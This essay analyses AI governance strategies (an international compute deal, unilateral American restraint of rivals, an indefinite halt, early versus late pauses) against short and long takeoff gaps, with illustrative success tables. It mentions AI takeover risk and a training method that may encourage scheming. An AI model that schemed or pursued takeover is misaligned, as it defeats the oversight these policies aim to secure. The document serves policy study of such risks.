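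Some critics think counting chips is the wrong defence. One reader of the announcement expects researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. If a new algorithm needed only a two-hundredth of the compute, the secret project in the scenario could do as much as all the world's AI researchers could in 2029. Thousands of smaller, uninspected groups would also become dangerous.

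Another reader thought this unlikely because he estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The reader wanted much stricter rules, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading discoveries. But a third reader pointed out that if only American and Chinese officials shared such an algorithm, each government could run it without the other knowing. The AI Futures Project was open to stricter rules but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

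It is also unclear how well regulators could restrain research that they know about. One critic imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. Academics notice that its model seems smarter, and the American regulator, which has 200 staff, raises the matter with India. By then European and American companies have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method may encourage scheming, and the regulator takes another month to call the President. The critic doubts that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. That slowdown would be valuable if the gap were five years long. In the scenario, however, it would extend the gap between TED-AI and superintelligence from two months to four, and half of that time would pass before the regulator in the example called the President.

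### If the deal breaks down

A country may also leave the deal openly. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in their interview that by then the world could have 10 to 100 times as many chips as when the deal began, and that a new race would go correspondingly faster.

In the example where superintelligence is ten doublings of software efficiency away, each doubling takes three months, and doubling compute helps as much as doubling software efficiency, the gap is 30 months. A country that leaves the deal with ten times as many chips can skip about three doublings and reach superintelligence in 20 months. With a hundred times as many, it needs ten months. Extra chips would also speed up research, so the real times would be shorter.

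Plan A would make the growth in chips reversible. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where each country's rival could quickly seize them. If the deal collapsed, each side would rather destroy its chips than lose them. The AI Futures Project calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Larsen argues that building the data centres is wise only if both destruction and verification are reliable and faster progress brings large benefits, for instance because secret projects are a serious danger. The plan's unofficial summary refers readers to Davidson's essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on whether the destruction would work.

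Destroying the new chips would not return the world to 2029, because people would still know every algorithm published since then and the models would be much better. If the deal failed in 2036 and governments kept their TED-AIs, they could be two months from superintelligence even with only the old chips, compared with about a year in 2029. However, they would have had several extra years of safety research. If TED-AI normally took two years to become superintelligence, there would be time to negotiate a second deal, so pausing at such a high capability level would be much less risky.

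### Plan B: one government uses force

Under Plan B, the American government restrains its own companies and hinders its rivals so that they don't catch up. This doesn't require China's consent.

America would have to slow China a great deal to gain the one to three years that Greenblatt envisages. If America is seven months ahead and wants to keep one month in reserve, it can delay for six months while China continues at its normal pace. To delay for a year, it would have to cut China's pace to half, and for three years, to a sixth. The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* slow China by 40%, which would extend the six-month delay to ten months.

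A government could start such attacks much sooner than it could verify a treaty, so Plan B suits a short gap better in this respect. In *AI 2027*, three months pass between the President's takeover of rival companies' compute and the 40% slowdown. A delay that long would use up a three-month gap, and a government that had not prepared attacks or had no legal powers over its companies would need longer.

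Cutting off the supply of chips works more slowly. If China's stock of AI chips would normally double every seven months, receiving no new ones would leave it with about a quarter fewer chips than it would otherwise have had after three months, and about 90% fewer after two years. Export controls therefore have little effect in a short gap but a large effect in a two-year gap. Over a longer period, China could make more of its own chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement cites a Reuters report that former engineers of the Dutch company ASML have built a Chinese prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, and that the Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028.

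Plan B lasts until the rival escapes the restrictions, the leader builds superintelligence or the two sides come to terms. ITmedia reports that the AI Futures Project fears a country about to lose the race would turn to cyberattacks, sabotage of data centres or conventional war before its rival could deploy a superintelligence. A shorter gap gives the losing country's leaders less time to try anything else. A long gap gives both sides time to negotiate, but also allows years of attacks and retaliation, any of which could escalate.

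If Plan B ends without a deal, the rival has a strong incentive to race and no reason to trust the other side's safety methods. The American government would also control most of the world's advanced AI, an outcome Plan A is supposed to prevent.

### Plan S: an indefinite halt

Plan S begins much like Plan A. Countries locate their chips and stop training new models, so if the gap is short, this deal also has to exist before coding is automated. After that, Plan S is simpler because inspectors only need to see that development has stopped, and nobody has to decide which research is safe or how fast to raise a ceiling.

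The AI Futures Project says Plan S might even be better than Plan A. In passages quoted by the unofficial summary, the group prefers Plan S if the deal would be stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety. It mainly worries that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Astral Codex Ten's count.

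The longer a deal has to last, the more likely it is to collapse. If the chance of collapse is 5% a year, a deal has a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 and a 28% chance of surviving the 25 years that some supporters of Plan S want. At 2% a year, those chances are 80% and 60%.

If the agreement collapses, Plan S leaves more time than Plan A to reach a second one. If Plan S stops AI near the level of the automated coder, nearly the whole gap remains when the halt ends, except for whatever new chips and ideas have cut from it. Under Plan A, the world may have reached TED-AI by then, with only the last part of the gap left. But Plan S also gives up the help of more capable AI with safety research. The extra time hardly matters if the gap is three months, but it could be worth more than that help if the gap is five years.

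A reader proposed that countries could make a collapse less dangerous by destroying a large share of their AI chips, chip factories and the machines that equip those factories, and by dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. He estimated that rebuilding and then training a leading AI would take 10 to 20 years. This delay would be the same whether the gap lasted three months or five years, so in a fast takeoff it would be nearly all the warning governments got.

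The AI Futures Project thought this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage if there were many licensed data centres, but could make its owner the only serious AI power if there were none. The reader replied that countries willing to blow up their own factories would also be willing to bomb a secret project, and put the chance that spies would find one at more than 70%.

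Another reader preferred to restrict compute heavily while allowing algorithms to improve. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases without a complete halt. This proposal depends even more than Plan A on the assumption that better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### The proposals of 2026

The public proposals of 2026 are much more modest than Plan A. Larsen told Axios that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", which implies that he expects it to take about a year by default. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks for an extra year or two. That is as long as Greenblatt's Plan B and far longer than one company's lead would allow, so rivals would have to slow down too. An extra year would turn a three-month gap into 15 months and a five-year gap into six years. Kokotajlo thinks solving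 alignment will probably take more than a year, so he would consider one extra year too little if takeoff is fast.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, asks for work on ways to pace automated research. This work could be a first step towards Plan A, since a deal would need such methods, but it is useful only if the methods are ready in time. The request therefore makes most sense if the automated coder is still at least a year or two away, or if the gap between it and superintelligence is long.

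Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, turn the letter's idea into a threshold policy. Governments would decide beforehand when automated research becomes too dangerous. If companies crossed that threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure how much automation will speed AI up, so they take no position on whether the gap will be short or long, but they warn that their strategy will be impossible without preparation now. By their figures, AI's abilities double every seven months in software and every five in cybersecurity, so they would double between two and four times in each field during 18 months of work on verification.

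In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development and warned that self-improving AI might be closer than many people believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The warning is about when takeoff starts, not how long it would last. The start date still affects the choice of plan, because an early start leaves less time to prepare a deal, however long the gap is.

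The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI. In June, shortly before Plan A appeared, China's top diplomat said that Beijing was speeding up its work on a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to a CNBC report cited by Semafor. Talks do not locate chips or limit training, so this is at most the beginning of Plan A. Kokotajlo imagines something closer to the cooperation between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact even though neither side trusts the other. Frequent contact matters a great deal if takeoff is fast. Delegations that met every two months would meet once or twice during a three-month gap, compared with about 30 times during a five-year one.

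## Which plans gain most from a slow takeoff, and how to choose when the gap is unknown

The logarithmic model can also compare the plans. It assumes that the time needed to solve the safety problem is equally likely to fall within each doubling. Suppose Plan D adds no delay, Plan C adds six months, Plan B adds 24 months and Plan A adds 120 months. The table gives the chance of solving the problem in time under each plan, for a short gap and a longer one. All the worked numbers in this section are illustrations, not forecasts.

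| Plan | Delay | Success with a 3-month gap | Success with a 24-month gap | Gain from the slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | None | 20% | 58% | 38 points |
| C | 6 months | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| B | 24 months | 60% | 71% | 10.5 points |
| A | 120 months | 88% | 91% | 3 points |

The less delay a plan supplies, the more it gains from a slow takeoff. Under Plan D, researchers have only the gap, so lengthening it from three months to 24 gives them eight times as long. Under Plan A, the same change takes them from 123 months to 144. A slow takeoff can partly make up for a bad plan, since Plan D with a 24-month gap does almost as well as Plan B with a three-month one.

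A slow takeoff strengthens the case for working on Plan A relative to Plan C. Moving from Plan D to Plan C adds 20 points with a three-month gap but only four with a 24-month gap. Moving from Plan D to Plan A adds 68 points with the shorter gap and 33 with the longer one. A small increase in the chance of Plan A is therefore worth about 3.4 times as much as the same increase in the chance of Plan C when the gap is short, and about eight times as much when it is long. Greenblatt's advice to put most effort into Plans C and D fits a short gap better than a long one.

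Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, agrees with a critic that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it and easy enough to solve before the deal unravels. In the model, Plan A changes the outcome if solving alignment takes between 3 and 123 months with the shorter gap, or between 24 and 144 months with the longer one. The second range covers about half as many doublings of the time needed, so Plan A adds about half as much.

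### Delays that end early or carry their own risk

The table assumes that every delay lasts as long as planned. In the comments on Mowshowitz's article, someone answering for Plan A's modellers estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040. If half of all such deals lasted only 60 months, Plan A's success rate would fall to 82% with the short gap and 86% with the longer one, but it would still be well ahead of Plan B's.

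*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives reasons to expect much shorter deals. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. Both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts development can catch up, and the less time its rival has to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that restarts two years in needs less than six. Preventing cheating therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the deal.

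With Gan's assumptions, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the deal unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about what each country gains and loses, so they are much less reliable than the mechanism. A deal that lasted only 18.9 months would have a 56% chance of success with the short gap and 69% with the longer one. An international agreement can therefore do slightly worse than Plan B if it doesn't last.

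Longer delays also leave more time for an accident or a war. With a three-month gap and the same 1% monthly risk of catastrophe as before, Plan B's chance of a good outcome falls from 60% to 46%, and Plan A's from 88% to 26%. Plan A would have to keep the monthly risk below about 0.5% to beat Plan B. Much of Plan A consists of inspections, secure data centres and limits on capability that are supposed to lower this risk. Without these measures, the ten extra years could do more harm than good.

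### Success if adopted and chance of adoption

A plan that would work very well may still contribute little because nobody adopts it. Its contribution is:

contribution = chance of adoption × (success if adopted − success otherwise)

There are few published estimates of either factor. For Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report a 5% to 20% chance of adoption and a 15% risk of catastrophe if adopted. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which has almost no safety effort. Gan uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which the risk is 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

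These figures don't all measure the same thing, since AI takeover is only one kind of total catastrophe, and none of them is broken down by fast and slow takeoff. They still show why the two factors should be kept separate. If Plan A cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, it reduces risk by 60 percentage points when adopted, or by 3 to 12 points after allowing for its chance of adoption. The risk cap reduces risk by 35 points when adopted, so it would contribute as much as Plan A if it were 1.7 times as likely to be adopted. That seems a modest requirement for a rule that one government could impose on its own companies.

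But the cap might not reduce global risk. In Gan's model, a monthly risk cap in the leading country lowers the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, but raises the global chance if a rival keeps racing. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up. Anyone who proposes a late slowdown by one country has to answer this objection. Reserving fixed shares of compute for customers and safety research would spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

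### Whether a slow takeoff makes agreement more likely

A slow takeoff improves Plan A only a little once governments have adopted it, but it could help much more by making adoption more likely. Suppose the chance of adoption is 5% with a three-month gap and 20% with a 24-month gap, and that Plan C happens otherwise. The overall chance of success then rises from 42% to 68%. Most of the increase, about 21 points, comes from Plan C working better. Plan A's greater chance of adoption adds 4.3 points, and its greater chance of success once adopted adds only 0.1.

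There are good reasons to expect the chance of adoption to rise in a slower takeoff. Astral Codex Ten argues that even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond to a takeoff that lasted only a year or two. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that a slow takeoff could bring public support on the scale of climate change, and perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. In the logarithmic model, each doubling of useful safety work adds 12.6 percentage points to the chance of success under Plans B, C and D. Under Plan A with the longer gap, it could add at most nine, because the chance of success is already 91%. So the extra work would also help most under the plans with the least delay.

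The same essay expected a slow takeoff to produce more competitors, which would mean more parties to any deal. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* objects instead that if AI's capabilities grow gradually, researchers may take each small step without asking where the whole series leads. Starting the particle collider at CERN and setting off the first nuclear bomb were single, clearly defined steps, so people could examine the danger beforehand. The essay offers this as a guess from very few examples. Even if it is right, a fast takeoff would have this advantage only if people recognised the danger before it began.

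The terms of a deal could also depend on the gap. Some critics of Plan A quoted by Mowshowitz think China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that keeps the United States ahead, which they expect Washington to demand. When the gap is long, a six-month lead gives a much smaller software advantage, so freezing AI where it stands would leave the two countries much closer to equal.

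But a more equal deal may be harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12. Preventing it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A slow takeoff could therefore make an agreement easier to sign but more likely to fail.

### An early or a late pause when nobody knows the gap

Suppose gaps of 3, 24 and 60 months are equally likely. A late pause of six months adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success if the gap is 3 months, 4.1 if it is 24 and 1.7 if it is 60, for an average of 8.6. More than three quarters of that average comes from the 3-month gap.

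People are also most likely to react too slowly when the gap is short. If the late pause starts in time in only 30% of short-gap cases, but always does in the others, its average benefit falls to 3.9 points. If each month of an early pause is worth a third of a month of late pause, a six-month early pause that is certain to happen does as much good as two extra months in the gap. It adds 3.8 points on average, nearly as much as the late pause.

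The two options are so close that a modest change in any assumption can reverse the order:

| Change to the assumptions | Average gain from the late pause | Average gain from the early pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Late pause starts in time in 10% of short-gap cases | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Late pause starts in time in 60% of short-gap cases | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| An early month is worth half a late one | 3.9 | 5.2 |
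| An early month is worth a fifth of a late one | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Early pause shortens every gap by one month | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Chance of a 3-month gap is 10% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Chance of a 3-month gap is 60% | 4.8 | 6.0 |

In the last two rows, the other two gaps share the remaining probability equally. A greater chance of a short gap favours the early pause here because people so often fail to start the late one in time. If they could count on starting it in time, a greater chance of a short gap would favour the late pause instead. The late pause is better at all three gap lengths if the chance of starting it in time with a three-month gap is above 46%.

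The most doubtful assumption is probably that the early pause is certain to happen. If it had an even chance, its average benefit would be 1.9 points. The overhang could also be worse than in the table. If it shortened every gap by a tenth, the early pause would still help with a three-month gap but would do slight harm with the two longer gaps.

People can sometimes pause both early and late. If an early pause doesn't use up the political support or the lead needed for a late one, doing both adds 7.1 points on average. Companies and governments should therefore ask whether an early pause would rule out a late one before they compare the value of early and late months.

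### Pausing at the start of the gap

A company could also pause as soon as it has an automated coder. It would not need to know how far away superintelligence was, and it would already have better AI for safety research than it has today. Gan studies such a pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The company spends all its compute on safety research, including the compute that normally serves customers, and then resumes its original development path.

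A company that waits keeps adding chips. If its compute doubles every six months, starting a year late lets it repeat its original progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can put some of the rest into safety while it advances. In Gan's scenario, one version of this policy reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

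The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan asks whether a company could keep the monthly risk below a fixed limit without reaching any milestone more than a year late. Without new safety work, the scenario's final model would be 57 times too dangerous. At the assumed productivity, making it safe enough would take about 17 months of research with all the company's compute. With an 18-month takeoff and a year's delay, the company would have 30 months, so it could succeed only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as assumed.

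If the final model is equally dangerous, the same calculation gives very different results for other gaps. A three-month takeoff leaves 15 months in total, so safety research would have to be at least 15% more productive than assumed. With a 60-month takeoff, 24% of the assumed productivity could be enough. These are minimums, because the company also needs compute to develop the AI.

Gan also considers waiting to pause until later, when safety research may be more productive, though a late pause cannot undo the risks people took before it began. Waiting may still be right if most of the danger comes at the very end and the company can stop in time. The model uses a one-year deadline in place of an active rival. A company with a six-month lead would usually have less time.

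### Does early automation mean a short gap?

Whether governments have time to prepare depends on both when the automated coder arrives and how long the gap lasts. Suppose the coder is equally likely to arrive in one year or five, and the gap is equally likely to last 3 months or 60. Governments start work today on the 18-month deal from the earlier example, which has to be in force by the middle of the gap. They miss that deadline only if the coder arrives early and the gap is short. The chance of this is a quarter if arrival date and gap length are unrelated, half if early arrival always means a short gap, and zero if early arrival always means a long one.

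Forecasters disagree about which is closer to the truth. In the AI Futures Model, an early automated coder tends to come with a fast takeoff. One reason to expect this is that the same rapid improvement can both bring the coder sooner and shorten the takeoff. The November 2026 forecasts also combine an early start with a high chance of very rapid progress afterwards.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite. The overhang of unused compute may be smaller now than later, so AI that arrives early may improve more gradually. Kokotajlo has made a similar point about late automation. The essay adds that today's leading companies may be easier to coordinate than the larger, more varied group that could exist later, because they are all Western and mostly acknowledge the risks.

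Both effects could be real, and they partly cancel. A planner should still revise the forecast of the gap if new evidence suggests the automated coder will arrive sooner. If that evidence raises the chance of a three-month gap from a third to 60%, the early pause goes from slightly worse than the late one to clearly better. By then, though, there may be little time left for an early pause.

### Working on short gaps first

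Lifland told AXRP that slow takeoffs are plausible but "feel less pressing because we can do stuff about them later." The example supports this. Preparations that raise the chance of a late pause starting in time from 30% to 60% add six points if the gap is three months, but only two on average across the possible gaps. If the gap is five years, people could make the same preparations after the automated coder arrives.

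But the argument applies only to work that people can postpone. An early pause is impossible once AI research is automated, and a government that has a long gap may not use it well. Giving the three gaps equal odds may also overstate the chance of the short one. The AI Futures Model gave it a lower probability in December 2025, although the November 2026 forecasts make it look more likely.

A plan designed for a fast takeoff can also suit a slow one poorly. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted Plan A to cover in more depth a world in which self-improvement slows down or stalls, though they expected the plan to be adaptable. If the gap were ten years even without a slowdown, the model would give researchers an 87% chance of success under Plan D. Ten more years of delay would then add at most 13 percentage points, compared with 68 when the gap is three months. Governments would therefore do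 better to prepare for a long slowdown than to commit to its length now.

### Preparations for any gap

Some work is useful whether the gap is short or long. In a discussion called *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world? (2021)*, one participant argued that alignment research was a top priority in both fast and slow takeoffs. In the logarithmic model, making safety research 25% more productive would add the same 4.1 points at each of the three gap lengths, slightly more than either pause adds on average in the first row of the table. It would also cause no delay, although nobody knows how hard such an improvement would be to achieve.

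*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends three kinds of work besides alignment research: standards and monitoring, information security, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. It argues that each can improve the odds by itself. Security is useful in a short gap because a theft could end the leader's only chance to pause, and in a long one because spies have years to attempt one. Standards let a company decide, before it is under pressure to continue, what would make it stop.

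Rodriguez and Cox report that, besides verification kits for data centres, Kokotajlo recommends chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more AI expertise in government, and auditing tools that protect private information. These measures would make it quicker to start a late pause and to negotiate an international deal.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends planning for several possible futures instead of describing one in great detail. Its main example is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who compare four scenarios and prefer one they call "Off Switch and Halt". According to the essay, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. Governments would have to build the ability to stop dangerous AI development before they needed it, and could use it for a six-month pause as well as an indefinite halt.

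Other preparations, such as restricting the supply of new chips or creating digital copies of human brains, are worth much more if the gap is long. With a limited budget, it makes sense to fund verification, security and safety research first, and to expand the slower projects if the evidence begins to favour a long gap.
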